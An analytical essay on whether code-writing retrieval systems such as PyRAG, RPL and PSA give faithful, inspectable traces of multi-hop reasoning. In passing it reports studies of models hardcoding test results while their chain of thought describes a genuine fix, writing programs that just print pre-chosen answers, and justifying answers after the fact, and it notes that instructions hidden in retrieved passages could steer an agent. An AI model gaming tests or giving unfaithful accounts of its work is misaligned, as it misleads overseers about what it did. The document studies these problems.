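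Gu acknowledges that combined support overstates the chance that an answer is right, by an average of 15 to 25 percentage points on the multi-hop benchmarks. Combined support is still useful for deciding which questions to leave unanswered. On MuSiQue, answering only the half of the questions with the highest support raised F1 from 63.0 to 84.7.

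## Whether the program shows how the answer was reached

A stated line of reasoning is faithful if it is the one that produced the answer. In a system that writes programs, this has to hold both when the model turns the question into code and when the code produces an answer. Running the program guarantees it for the second step. Python returned "no" to the *Freakonomics* question because the four stored replies and the rule in the code gave "no". There is no similar guarantee for the first step. The model may work out the steps as it writes them, or it may settle on an answer and then write code that returns it, and the program can look the same either way.

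The link from code to answer is weaker when a PyRAG program ends with a call to the answerer, which can reply from memory.

Jia and colleagues have a term for what can go wrong there. Besides being sufficient and necessary, they say, a faithful chain of thought should be complete, so that once we know the chain of thought *C*, the prompt *P* tells us almost nothing more about the answer *A*:

I(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0

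PyRAG's final call can fail this test. A program that does its last step in Python does better, because Python never reads the question. But the following program also passes:

```
final_answer = "John William Henry II"
```

A program that only returns a hard-coded name contains no reasoning, yet it is sufficient because the code determines the answer, complete because the code needs nothing from the question, and necessary because changing the name changes the result. All three properties concern the path from the written reasoning to the answer, so testing for them can't reveal whether the model chose the answer before writing the program.

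### What Faithful Chain-of-Thought guarantees

Lyu and colleagues built their method around the same division. Their argument has three premises:

1. A language model translates the question into a chain of symbolic statements.
2. A deterministic solver computes the answer from that chain and nothing else.
3. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer.

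Lyu and colleagues conclude that the chain is a faithful explanation of the answer. This follows for the solver's part of the work, which is more than a prose explanation can guarantee. But the premises don't cover how the model arrived at the chain, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that this translation step remains opaque. In their example about whether a pear would sink, the model could have decided on the answer first and then chosen densities to match, and the solver would have derived the same result. In PyRAG, the second premise also fails on every line that calls `answer`.

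*Logic-LM* (2023), which translates logic problems for a solver, says its reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". This condition confuses faithfulness with accuracy. If the model mistranslates a problem, the solver still works from the translation, so the translation faithfully shows how the system reached a wrong answer. A correct translation doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, because the model can solve the problem before writing the translation.

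Even checking whether a program translates a problem accurately is hard. *HyperLogic* (2026) is a benchmark of Chinese logic problems whose reference answers come from running code. Its developers had two models translate the problems independently, and added several rounds of auditing and a review by human experts. They still warn that both models may have misread a problem in the same way.

Some programs written by models skip the reasoning, and this may not lower their accuracy scores. *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics* (Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow, 2025) sorts programs by how they reach their answers. Its "No Logic" class covers programs that return a result without computing it, or that do the reasoning only in comments. On MATH500, a set of difficult school problems, Qwen2.5-7B's "No Logic" programs were right 62.5% of the time, against 48.6% for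 those that called a mathematical library. For the older StarCoder2, the figures were 46.1% and 10%.

Models may skip the work mostly on problems they find easy or remember, so these figures don't show that skipping it helps. The figures also come from an automatic classifier that agreed with human labels only 81% of the time. But a developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer the programs that do the calculation.

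### Solving the problem before writing the program

Prose reasoning has the same weakness, even in recent models. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) cites Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models leave out cues that influenced their answers, and Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), who found that models justify answers after the fact. Jia and colleagues try to train away a behaviour in which a model "repairs" a program by hardcoding the results of the visible tests while its chain of thought describes a real analysis of the bug. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small models to explain code and make a claim that a program could check. In 98.6% of cases, the model's internal state during the explanation encoded the correct claim, but the explanations were fluent descriptions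 of unrelated algorithms.

Amonkar and colleagues gave three reasoning models 100 problems from each of four tasks: finding a time for a meeting, planning a day of meetings in different places, solving logic grid puzzles, and stacking blocks. The models had to write a program in either Python or a declarative language, in which the program states the conditions and a solver searches for an answer that meets them. The researchers told the models in the prompt to leave the solving to the program. This produced 2,000 outputs, each with some reasoning in prose followed by a program.

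A toy problem from the paper shows what the researchers were looking for. Ann, Bob and Cy have to sit in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. Two Python programs for it might look like this:

```
# The answer is typed in
print({"Ann": 1, "Bob": 2, "Cy": 3})

# The program searches for an answer
from itertools import permutations
for ann, bob, cy in permutations([1, 2, 3]):
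    if ann < bob and cy != 1:
        print({"Ann": ann, "Bob": bob, "Cy": cy})
        break
```

Both print the same seating plan. If the model has already tried out chairs for Ann, Bob and Cy in its prose, it has done the work the program was meant to do. Amonkar and colleagues call this solver-like behaviour and found it in 85% of the generations, where it took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. In 77%, the model had written out a complete answer before it started the program.

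Most of this effort was redundant, because the program usually worked out the answer again. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163, or 9%, took at least part of the answer from the earlier reasoning. The table shows how each kind of program did when that earlier answer was wrong:

| Kind of program | Programs | Earlier answer wrong | Program still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded: prints the earlier answer | 47 | 19 | 0 |
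| Partly fixed: computes an answer around some earlier decisions | 88 | 13 | 1 |
| Steered: searches in an order that leads to the earlier answer | 28 | 2 | 2 |
| Independent: searches under all the conditions | 1,628 | 84 | about 27 |

The hardcoded programs repeated every error in the earlier answers. When the earlier answer was right, all 26 hardcoded programs that the researchers could check were also right, so checking only the output would not distinguish them from programs that search.

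Of the 84 independent programs in the last row, 37 printed exactly the same wrong answer as the earlier reasoning, even though they did a real search. One likely explanation is that the model misread a condition and put the same misreading into the code. A program can therefore compute the answer itself without providing an independent check on the reasoning.

The 9% figure may not carry over to other models and tasks. GPT-OSS-120B wrote 40 of the 47 hardcoded programs, and all 40 were Python programs for planning a day of meetings. Another language model assigned the labels. Its labels matched a person's on 38 of the 40 programs that person checked, but the person had seen the model's evidence. The study also excludes the leading closed models, because their developers release at most a summary of the reasoning.

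Warning the models not to solve the problem themselves made them do so only about a quarter less often. On one task, one wording of the warning cut GPT-OSS-120B's hardcoded programs from 40 to none, but its partly hardcoded programs rose from 11 to 15. Another wording cut the hardcoded programs to one and the partly hardcoded ones to 7. Many programs still followed an order of meetings that the model had chosen in advance, which is harder to spot than a typed-in answer.

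Hiding the values worked much better. The researchers replaced names, times and places with placeholders such as `Person1` and `T1`, and the program received the real values only when it ran. Solver-like reasoning fell by 97%, from 2,820 tokens per problem to 78. Accuracy didn't fall (it rose by 2.6 points, which could be chance), so the models evidently didn't need to solve these problems to write good programs. They tested this with two models on the two scheduling tasks, where the values are easy to separate from the rest of the problem.

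### Facts the program still has to fetch

In PyRAG, a fact that hasn't been looked up yet is similar to a placeholder. When the planner writes a query about `{castle}`, the variable has no value. If the planner can't name the castle David Gregory inherited without a search, it can't work out how many storeys the castle has, so it has to write the steps for finding out. This is a good reason to expect fewer hardcoded answers in retrieval than in scheduling, where the prompt contains everything needed to solve the problem.

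The comparison fails when the model has memorised the fact. Amonkar and colleagues' models couldn't identify `Person1`, but PyRAG's planner sees David Gregory's name and may remember the castle. A model can also misremember, as the "iTunes" query shows.

Shi and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B, the model PyRAG uses as its answerer, scores 18.3% on HotpotQA without any passages. PyRAG scores 34.0%. If PyRAG also gets all of the model's questions right, more than half of PyRAG's correct answers are to questions the model could have answered without searching. On MuSiQue the scores are 3.1% and 11.8%, so the share would be about a quarter. Some of the model's correct answers without passages are probably lucky guesses, especially on questions with only two possible answers.

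These rates also depend on how researchers question the model. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) tested the same model without search and got similar results on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, but 24.6% on 2WikiMultihopQA, almost double the 12.6% that Shi and colleagues report. A model that can't answer the whole question may still remember the castle's name and write it into the program, even though no search has found it.

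PyRAG could make the placeholders real by hiding the names in the question from the planner. In the Apple Remote question, the planner would see only `thing1` and might write:

```
docs1 = retrieve(f"Which program was {thing1} designed to control?")
program = answer(f"Which program was {thing1} designed to control?", docs1)
docs2 = retrieve(f"What can control {program}?")
```

Python would insert "Apple Remote" when the program ran. A planner that doesn't know what `thing1` is has no reason to write "iTunes". The name would also have to be hidden from the decomposer, which could otherwise pass it on. Hiding names might make the plans worse, because a good plan can depend on whether `thing1` is a film or a football club. It also wouldn't stop the answerer from relying on memory in the `answer` calls, since the answerer has to see the real names.

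### Testing for memory

MuSiQue includes the answer to each intermediate question, which makes it simple to check how often planners write from memory. A script could search every program for those answers and ignore any that also appear in the question. If "Kinnairdy Castle" is in the code for the castle question, a model supplied it before the first search. Common answers such as "United States" would cause some false alarms.

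This wouldn't detect an answerer that reads the passages but answers from memory. *Demystifying deep search* (2025) suggests a way to identify the questions where that could happen. When an agent's searches miss a necessary fact, the evaluation tests whether the agent already knows it by asking about it directly. For PyRAG, we could ask the answerer each intermediate question without passages, then report accuracy separately for questions where it knew none of the facts. Correct answers to those questions should depend mostly on the passages.

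A stronger test is to replace Gregory's castle in the corpus with an invented one. If the real name still turns up, where it first appears helps identify its source. If "Kinnairdy Castle" is in the code, it came from the planner's or decomposer's training. If it first appears as the value of `castle`, it came from the answerer's training or from a page that still contains the original fact.

*CRiT-QA* is a version of this test for models that receive the passages directly. It uses questions from MuSiQue, with a fictional answer at every step. Qwen2.5-7B got 35.0% right with the original passages and 24.8% with the fictional ones. Adding misleading passages that branch off at different steps reduced this to 19.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score also fell by about 8 points when the answers became fictional. Without passages, both models scored zero, so memory can't have produced the correct fictional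 answers.

Harder passages could also explain the drop, so it would help to count how often a model gave the real answer instead of the fictional one. *CRiT-QA* also can't show whether a model would have written good queries. Rousseau and colleagues' DeepStress experiment comes closer because its agents wrote queries, but they reasoned in prose.

Running the test on PyRAG would take more work, because the tester would have to add the altered pages to a corpus of millions of pages and change every other page that mentions the real castle's inheritance.

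### Right answers with wrong steps

Two of the successes that Shi and colleagues present contain a wrong intermediate answer. In the Formula One example, the step that should have found one Force India driver stored two names, Rodríguez and Pérez. In the final prompt, both were listed as the Mexican podium drivers, and the answerer correctly chose Rodríguez.

The program got the right answer because one of its steps was faulty. If that step had worked, the answerer would have received a prompt that listed Pérez as the only Mexican podium driver, along with the question of who else there was. Rodríguez's name would have been missing from the prompt, so the answerer could have supplied it only from memory.

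Oddly, the planner described the variable as a list of podium drivers, although its own query was for someone else. Shi and colleagues don't explain why the description fits the faulty value much better than the correct one, even though the planner should have written it before either value existed.

In the *Freakonomics* example, the wrong reply that the film is not a documentary did not change the answer. But a reader who trusted the trace would be given two reasons for the "no", one of which is false.

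Questions like this hide errors easily. Suppose each of the four replies has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Three of the true replies are "yes" and one is "no", so the final answer is wrong only if the "no" flips and the others don't:

0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.07

The chance of at least one wrong reply is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. The program would answer correctly 93% of the time, but 29% of those correct answers would come with at least one wrong reply. On a bridge question, a wrong castle would usually lead to a wrong number of storeys, so fewer errors would go unnoticed.

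A right answer, then, doesn't certify the trace behind it. Kim, Lee and Kim measured how often the two come apart in systems that search while reasoning in prose. They took 500 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, and had a language model, QwQ-32B, judge every step before the final answer. Among the runs that ended in a right answer, these are the shares with at least one flawed step:

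| System | Right answers | With a flawed step |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonRAG | 430 | 21.6% |
| PRO-Step | 474 | 26.8% |
| StepSearch | 457 | 33.0% |
| Search-R1 | 439 | 33.3% |
| PRO-Step trained without step scores | 447 | 40.3% |

The version in the last row learned from a reward based only on final answers, as PyRAG-RL does. Of the steps it learned to prefer, 19.8% were flawed steps that had led to success, compared with 10.7% for the full method. But the judge, QwQ-32B, also produced the labels used to train the full method, so part of the improvement may come from learning to match its judgments.

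The percentages are uncertain. The judge, QwQ-32B, agreed with human labels on 84% of steps in a sample of 50 runs. When Claude Opus 4.7 checked 500 steps, the two models agreed on 91% of final answers but only 77% of searches and 56% of reasoning steps. The table leaves out final answers, where agreement was highest. One flawed step is enough for a run to be counted as flawed, so even a few wrong rejections could inflate the percentages. If the judge wrongly rejected one sound step in ten, it would find a flaw in 19% of perfect runs with two intermediate steps. The true rates could also be higher, since Claude was slightly stricter than QwQ-32B. A "flawed" step can be a poor search as well as a false statement, so the category is broader than the errors in PyRAG's two examples.

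Coding agents have a similar problem. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that between 0.5% and 23.2% of successful runs, depending on the model, were "lucky passes", where the patch was correct but the process scored badly. This isn't a rate of wrong steps either, because the score also penalises wasted effort, and 15 of the 122 lucky passes had just taken a different valid approach.

MuSiQue includes intermediate answers, so a script could check PyRAG's programs without a judge model. For each program that gets the final answer right, the script would compare the values of its variables with MuSiQue's intermediate answers and count the mismatches. Someone would then have to check the mismatches by hand, since many would come from different wording or from a different but valid way of splitting up the question.

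## Programs that control the search but not the reasoning

Comparing variables with reference answers works for PyRAG because its variables hold intermediate answers, such as the name of a castle. In several systems from 2026, the variables hold only documents. The language model in these systems writes code to retrieve, filter, rank and merge documents. It reads what the code returns, reasons about it in prose, and either writes more code or answers the question.

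Kim, Xiao and colleagues built one of these systems, Retrieval Program Learning (RPL). With its functions, a program for the castle question might start like this:

```
query = "Which castle did David Gregory inherit?"
docs = dense_retrieval(query, top_k=20)
print(rerank(query, docs, top_k=3))
```

The program fetches 20 passages and prints the best three. Only printed text reaches the model, which works out that the castle is Kinnairdy Castle and writes a second program:

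```
query = "How many storeys does Kinnairdy Castle have?"
docs = dense_retrieval(query, top_k=20)
print(rerank(query, docs, top_k=3))
```

Neither program has an `answer` call or a variable called `castle`. The model wrote the castle's name directly into the second query, so no data dependency links the name to a passage.

### Search as Code

These designs mainly save space in the model's context, the text it can read as it writes. An ordinary search agent reads every result, relevant or not. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (February 2026) announced that Claude models would write code to filter web pages before reading them. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, this raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 45.3% to 61.6%.

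In June, the search company Perplexity introduced Search as Code, which gives models control over more of the search process. The Decoder's *Perplexity's "Search as Code" lets AI models write their own search pipelines* describes three layers. A model chooses a strategy and writes Python, a sandbox runs the code, and a software kit breaks Perplexity's search engine into functions for retrieving, filtering, ranking and removing duplicates.

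Perplexity's main example is a request for 200 critical software vulnerabilities, each with the vendor's own advisory and the version that fixed it. The model's script searched in parallel, with queries suited to how each vendor writes its bulletins. It then ran more searches to fill gaps in the results and checked that the details of each entry matched. This took 85% fewer tokens than Perplexity's standard pipeline. Across five benchmarks, Search as Code beat that pipeline by 5.5 to 19.8 points.

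### Retrieval Program Learning

RPL gives the model up to three turns per question. The model can search by matching words or meaning, and it can call other functions to merge lists, remove duplicates and rerank passages with a separate model.

Kim, Xiao and colleagues trained RPL with a reward for correct final answers, which reveals little about which search decisions helped. They therefore added a procedure called program mutation:

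1. Take the last program from an unsuccessful run and keep the wording of its queries.
2. Change the kind of search, the number of passages it fetches or keeps, or which of the queries it uses.
3. Run the new version and check whether it finds the known supporting passages or, if the dataset doesn't mark any, text containing an accepted answer.
4. If it does, let the model continue from the new results, and train it briefly on the improved program.

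If the model still answers incorrectly, the program stays in the training data but the answer doesn't count. Ordinary training then resumes.

These are the average exact match scores, in per cent, on seven benchmarks, three of them single-fact:

| System | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 46.9 | 49.4 |
| RPL, searching by meaning only | 47.3 | 48.5 |
| RPL, both kinds of search | 47.8 | 49.1 |
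| RPL, all functions | 48.7 | 52.2 |
| RPL, all functions and program mutation | 51.5 | 53.1 |

Search-R1 writes plain queries and searches only by meaning. Limited to the same kind of search, RPL did slightly better than Search-R1 with the smaller model and slightly worse with the larger one, so writing code made little difference by itself. The gains came with the extra functions and program mutation. Search-R1 had no reranker, while RPL used one with 4 billion parameters. A fairer test of whether writing code helps would give Search-R1 a fixed pipeline with the same reranker.

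Programs have a clearer purpose on GlobalQA, a benchmark whose questions require counting or sorting documents across a whole collection. With the 8-billion-parameter model, RPL scored 19.1 F1, compared with 13.6 for Search-R1 and 12.1 for MARAG-R1, an agent that calls search tools one at a time. All three scores are low, but RPL needed little more than one round of searching per question.

### Programmatic Search Agent

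Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Programmatic Search Agents*, describe a system, PSA, that writes its code in successive cells, like those of a Python notebook. The cells share a workspace, so a later cell can use documents that an earlier one stored without searching again. Five operations are available:

- `retrieve` fetches up to 20 documents.
- `filter` keeps those that meet a condition, such as having a certain title.
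- `rerank` keeps up to 10 of the most relevant.
- `extract` uses a small language model to pick one passage from each of up to 10 documents.
- `dedupe` removes duplicates.

The last line of each cell selects what the model receives. For everything else in the workspace, the model receives only the names, types and sizes of the stored collections.

Qian and colleagues compared PSA with two other agents on the same search system. The query-based agent can only write queries, and each one goes through a fixed pipeline. The tool-based agent has PSA's operations and workspace but no code, so it has to wait for the result of a search before asking for a reranking. Averaged over five language models, these are the percentages of questions that each agent answered correctly:

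| Agent | InfoSeek-Eval (300 questions) | BrowseComp-Plus (830 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Query-based | 77.5 | 47.9 |
| Tool-based | 79.7 | 48.1 |
| PSA | 81.5 | 55.5 |

PSA leads the query-based agent by 4.00 and 7.56 points. Comparing PSA with the tool-based agent is a better test of the effect of code, because the two are otherwise the same. PSA leads the tool-based agent by 1.8 points and, on BrowseComp-Plus, by 7.3 points. The BrowseComp-Plus lead falls to 2.9 points without one model, Qwen3.8-Flash, which did very badly with the tools.

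PSA also needs enough turns to outperform the query-based agent. In a test on 128 BrowseComp-Plus questions with Qwen3.8-Flash, PSA scored 35.2% with a limit of 10 decisions, slightly below the query-based agent's 39.1%. With limits of 30 to 50 decisions, PSA was ahead by 12 to 13 points.

### What an inspector can see beforehand

PyRAG generates its whole program before searching, so an inspector can read every planned lookup in advance, including mistaken ones like the "iTunes" query.

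When PSA writes a program in cells, an inspector can see only the next cell. Qian and colleagues publish a run in which the question is about a First World War battle with 372 casualties among 600 Australian troops, and PSA answered "Battle of the Nek" after its thirteenth cell. An inspector could have approved each cell in turn, but without knowing which cells would follow.

In return, the model can change its plan when it reads something unexpected. This flexibility also gives hostile text more influence than it has in PyRAG. The model reads passages before it writes the next cell, so an instruction hidden in a passage could change what that cell does.

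Names in later queries are as hard to trace to a source as those in any search agent's log. The eighth cell in the battle example searches for "Bernard Freyberg", the commander of New Zealand's force in the Second World War, and the code doesn't show whether his name came from retrieved text or from the model's training.

RPL's prompt may even encourage guessing. One of its sample programs searches for the director of *Inception* and the birthplace of Christopher Nolan at the same time, although Nolan is the answer to the first search. PyRAG's planner can use a variable instead of guessing the name, but RPL's model would have to wait for the first result and then write a second program.

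Typed names also make replays harder. In RPL or PSA, the model writes the later queries as fixed text after reading the earlier results. A changed castle name wouldn't carry over into those queries, so the model would have to write them again. Kim, Xiao and colleagues avoid this problem by mutating only the last program in a run.

### Documents retrieved, processed and read

In PyRAG, the passages that a search returns normally go straight to the answerer. When code selects what the model sees, a trace has to distinguish three sets of documents: those the search retrieved, those the code processed, and those whose text the model read. Two consecutive cells from the battle example show how different these can be:

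| Set | Cell 6 | Cell 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | up to 40 documents from two searches | none |
| Processed | reranked and reduced to 20 passages | 3 of those 20 passages |
| Read | short entries for all 20, longer notes for 4 | 2 passages |

The sixth cell had stored passages without showing the model the longer notes. The seventh cell retrieved nothing, but it gave the model new evidence by finding stored passages about Alexander Godley, who commanded New Zealand's force in the First World War.

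If a trace records only the retrieved documents, a reader can misidentify the cause of a failure. In SupportChain, Gu counted failures where the search missed the right passage and failures where the model didn't get the answer from it. In RPL or PSA, the code can also discard the right passage after the search finds it. The seventh cell, for example, kept only passages from articles with one of three exact titles. A similar filter for "John William Henry II" would discard the article PyRAG used, titled "John W. Henry". Python would not raise an exception, and the model would not see his birth date.

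Recording only what the model read isn't enough either, because an inspector couldn't tell whether the search had missed the article or the filter had removed it. On counting questions, the model may not need to read any documents, because an RPL program can process hundreds and print a single number. The evidence for the answer is then in the documents the program processed.

The coverage score on GlobalQA counts every document that RPL retrieved, including those the program never printed. RPL's higher score, 33.0 against MARAG-R1's 24.2, therefore doesn't show that its model read more of the relevant documents.

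### Supporting passages that never arrived

Qian and colleagues measured how much useful evidence is lost between retrieval and reading. They used the query-based agent, so the losses came from a fixed pipeline, not model-written code. In 128 runs on BrowseComp-Plus, language models labelled the passages that supported the answer or one of the question's conditions. They found 370 such passages across 92 questions. All 370 had reached the pipeline's extraction step, which chooses what to show the agent.

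The agent received 153 of them at the first opportunity and 59 after later searches. It never received the other 158, or 42.7%. Part of this loss is built in, because the extraction step passes on only one passage per page in each search. The agent may also have learned some of the missing facts from other passages, so 42.7% probably overstates the share of facts it missed.

To find out whether the losses mattered, the researchers replayed 55 runs up to the first search that left out a supporting passage. They replaced one passage in the results with the missing one, taken from the same page, and let the agent continue. For comparison, they also let it continue with the original results.

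In 30 of the runs, the original results included no supporting passage. For these runs, the swap raised success from 63.3% to 80.0% and reduced the average number of later searches from 10.7 to 3.9. In the other 25, where the original results included some support, success was 88.0% with or without the swap.

The gain in success is five questions, all from the first of two batches. In the second batch, 8 of the 11 runs succeeded both with and without the swap, but the swap cut the number of later searches by almost half. The experiment is therefore better evidence that missing passages cause unnecessary searches than that they cause wrong answers.

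It also shows why a list of retrieved pages isn't an adequate trace. At the moment of the swap, both versions of a run had retrieved the same pages.

PSA lets the model return to stored documents, which could recover some of these passages, but Qian and colleagues don't report the same measurement for it. PSA's extraction step is also limited to one passage per page, and a cell's output can omit passages that were extracted. There is little reason to show the model everything. PSA's usual output contained 37.2% less text than a version that displayed every passage extracted in the current cell, and it led to five more correct answers out of 128, a difference that could be chance.

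The provider determines how much of this a developer can record. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a service that returns the model's program, each call it made and its final output. If the developer's own application runs the searches, it also has the results and could rerun the filters on them to recover the processed set. OpenAI advises against using programs for searches where each result should influence the next decision, or where citations must be kept and the program doesn't preserve them.

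Anthropic's *Web search tool* gives the developer the title and address of each result but encrypts the text. An optional setting also leaves out results that the model's code has already used. This removes the record of the results the code chose from, but doesn't affect the model, which receives only the code's output.

### Between one cell and the next

Even a trace with all three sets leaves out how the model got from the output of one cell to the code of the next. In PSA, the model decides between cells which battle fits the clues and what to check next. In the replay experiment, Qian and colleagues could likewise restore the saved searches and their results, but not the model's unrecorded reasoning. Both versions of each run lacked that reasoning, so the comparison is fair, but neither restarted the agent exactly as it had been.

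PSA prompts the model to keep brief planning notes in the workspace, which may help an inspector, but to give the final answer without explanation. PyRAG's last call at least lists the facts that are supposed to lead to the answer.

RPL's model writes its reasoning before each program, so researchers can save that text, although it may not be a faithful account. With commercial models, researchers often can't save even that. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's full reasoning. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but recent Claude models omit it by default. Several of them may also refuse to include their internal reasoning in the answer if asked. OpenAI likewise withholds the full text and provides summaries only on request. The PSA experiments used five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. A developer could save that model's cells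 and their outputs, but at most a summary of the reasoning between them.

A summary might say that the model had identified the castle and would now look up how many storeys it has. The summary would be accurate whether the model had read the castle's name or remembered it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives some idea of how much a shorter record can miss. In its tests of open-weight models, reading only the final answers missed 55.4% of the cases in which the model's thinking acknowledged the influence of a misleading hint. A summary of the thinking might miss fewer.

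Developers could recover part of what PyRAG records by requiring the model to store each finding before it searches again:

```
castle = {"value": "Kinnairdy Castle", "passage": 2}
assert castle["value"] in shown[castle["passage"]]
```

Here `shown` would hold the passages the model has read. The second line checks that the name appears in the cited passage, and later queries could insert the stored value instead of a typed name. The model could still have remembered the castle and then looked for a passage to cite.

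## Finding the faulty step from a trace

Shi and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100 wrong HotpotQA answers by cause. About half were due to missing passages. The second-largest group was due to uncertain intermediate answers that caused errors in later steps, followed by refusals, in which the program ran as planned but the answerer declined to answer. Program errors accounted for about 5%.

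The caption conflicts with the main text, attributing about 95% of the failures to the answerer. Perhaps it blames the answerer for every failure that isn't a program error, but an answerer can't use a passage it never received. A developer would work on the searches if they believed the main text, but on the answerer if they believed the caption.

The categories also overlap. In the main text, Shi and colleagues use the Kirton End failure, where the program searched for the population of "unknown", as their example of an intermediate error that spread. In the caption under that program, they call it a retrieval failure. Both descriptions are reasonable, but someone sorting failures has to pick one, and the paper gives no rule for choosing. It also doesn't report how many people sorted the failures or how often they agreed.

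They nevertheless claim that traces pinpoint errors, writing in a caption that the trace of the Apple Remote failure "makes the failure point unambiguous". The planner wrote "iTunes" instead of using the stored name, and the faulty line is easy to see. But the caption's first sentence places the error in the decomposition stage, and two sentences later the caption places it in the planning stage, which a different agent handles.

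The people who located these errors had also built the system and knew the reference answers. They did not ask outside readers to find the errors or have a control group look for them in prose logs of the same failures, so their prediction that prose would hide the "iTunes" mistake is untested.

### A passage that never arrived

Missing passages, the largest group of failures, can have different causes. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls a passage unreachable if no query would make the retriever return it, and unasked if some query would have retrieved it but the system never sent that query. The passage is absent from the trace in both cases, so the trace alone can't distinguish them.

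In one example, the question is who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. Frederick Douglass published it, and the reference answer is Helen Pitts Douglass. A search agent found a passage about William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper. It spent its remaining searches on Nell's marriage, although the collection contained the passage about Douglass's wife.

A reader who sees several searches about Nell may suspect the queries. When the queries look sensible, it is much harder to tell whether a different wording would have found the passage. In symbols, if *R*(*q*) is the set of passages that the retriever returns for query *q*, then:

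passage *p* is reachable if *p* ∈ *R*(*q*) for at least one query *q*

If someone recovers a missing passage with the same retriever and collection, the original system could have found it too, because one successful query proves that a passage is reachable. Failing to recover it doesn't prove that it is unreachable, since proving that would require trying every possible query.

PyRAG users can run this test themselves. In the Apple Remote case it takes one line:

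```
retrieve("What can control Front Row?")
```

If a passage about the keyboard's function keys comes back, the planner's query was at fault. If it doesn't, the user can only try another wording.

### A register of open questions

To measure how much a search agent gains from better guidance, Wei and colleagues gave one a register, a list of the smaller questions it has to answer. The system first searches with the original question, then a language model reads the results and writes the list. Each entry has a status (pending, active, resolved or retired), a short note and the passages that support it.

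The active entry guides the next search. The model marks an entry resolved when it judges the evidence sufficient, or retired when the evidence contradicts it. Ordinary code prevents the model from silently dropping an open entry or erasing a recorded passage. The system is supposed to answer once no entry is open or it has used up its search budget.

In one run, an entry asked when Houston became the capital of Texas. The agent read that the capital is Austin, retired the entry, searched again for the birthplace of the musician in the question, and found that it was Austin. PyRAG's fixed plan doesn't allow this kind of revision.

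Wei and colleagues compared this system with A-RAG, the same agent without the register, on 1,000 MuSiQue questions. Both used GPT-4o-mini and the same retriever. They assigned each wrong answer to one category:

| Category | A-RAG | With the register |
|---|---|---|
| A needed passage was missing | 382 | 234 |
| Reasoning error | 52 | 138 |
| The system gave up | 36 | 70 |
| The two scoring methods disagreed | 81 | 91 |
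| All wrong answers | 551 | 533 |

Failures with missing evidence fell by 148, but accuracy, as judged by a language model, rose only from 44.9% to 50.2%. Wei and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty moves from finding evidence to checking whether it is enough. With the register, the model often marked an entry as resolved too early and answered without all the evidence.

The fall of 148 is less certain than it looks, because the categories mean different things for the two systems. If the register system resolved an entry too early and then answered wrongly, the researchers counted a reasoning error, even though a passage was missing. A-RAG has no register, so they usually counted its similar mistakes as missing evidence.

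Wei and colleagues acknowledge this difference but don't report how many of the 138 reasoning errors were premature resolutions. If all of them were, the register system would have 372 failures with a missing passage in these two categories, only 10 fewer than A-RAG. With a second retriever, the published count falls from 383 to 274, but under the same assumption it rises slightly to 395. The true counts for the register system are probably between the published figures and these recalculated ones.

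The accuracy gain is uncertain too. An accuracy of 50.2% means 498 wrong answers, but the table lists 533, which would be an accuracy of 46.7%. Wei and colleagues mention the mismatch but don't explain it. With the second retriever, accuracy rose by only half a point. With the first, the register system also read about 40% more retrieved text per question than A-RAG, so part of any gain could come from reading more.

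Individual recoveries are still good evidence, since A-RAG must have been able to reach any passage that the register system found. PyRAG probably never searched for some of its missing passages either, but its failure breakdown doesn't show how many. To estimate the number on MuSiQue, a script could send the benchmark's intermediate question for each missing passage to PyRAG's retriever, with the correct names filled in, and count how often the passage comes back.

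### Separating the search from the reading

A second test can show whether the answerer would have answered correctly if the search had found the right documents. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, had models answer questions that each required two to four facts from news articles. In one condition, the system searched 609 articles, and in the other, the model received every article it needed plus 20 irrelevant ones. The models also had to cite the lines they used, so the researchers could score the answer and the evidence separately.

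They found that a search returns at least one relevant passage much more reliably than it returns all of them, and they attribute most of the difficulty of these questions to retrieval. Their search ranked passages by similarity to the question, without the follow-up queries a multi-hop system would send. Those queries may have found some of the passages it missed.

Someone diagnosing a PyRAG run could do the same on a small scale by passing the missing passage to `answer` and checking the reply. If the reply is correct, the search was the problem. If it is still wrong, a better search alone wouldn't have fixed the step. The test requires knowing which passage is missing, so it is more useful for benchmarks than for ordinary users.

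### Can people find errors more easily in code?

The closest available experiment used arithmetic instead of retrieval. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 university students worked solutions to school maths problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats, decided whether each was correct, and named the faulty step if it wasn't. Nine of the ten contained a deliberately inserted error.

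The first format was plain prose. The second added coloured values, a problem summary and buttons for moving through the steps. The third had similar aids but presented the solution as pseudo-code, with a panel showing the variables. The fourth was a graph with values as nodes and operations as links.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
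| Interactive prose | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

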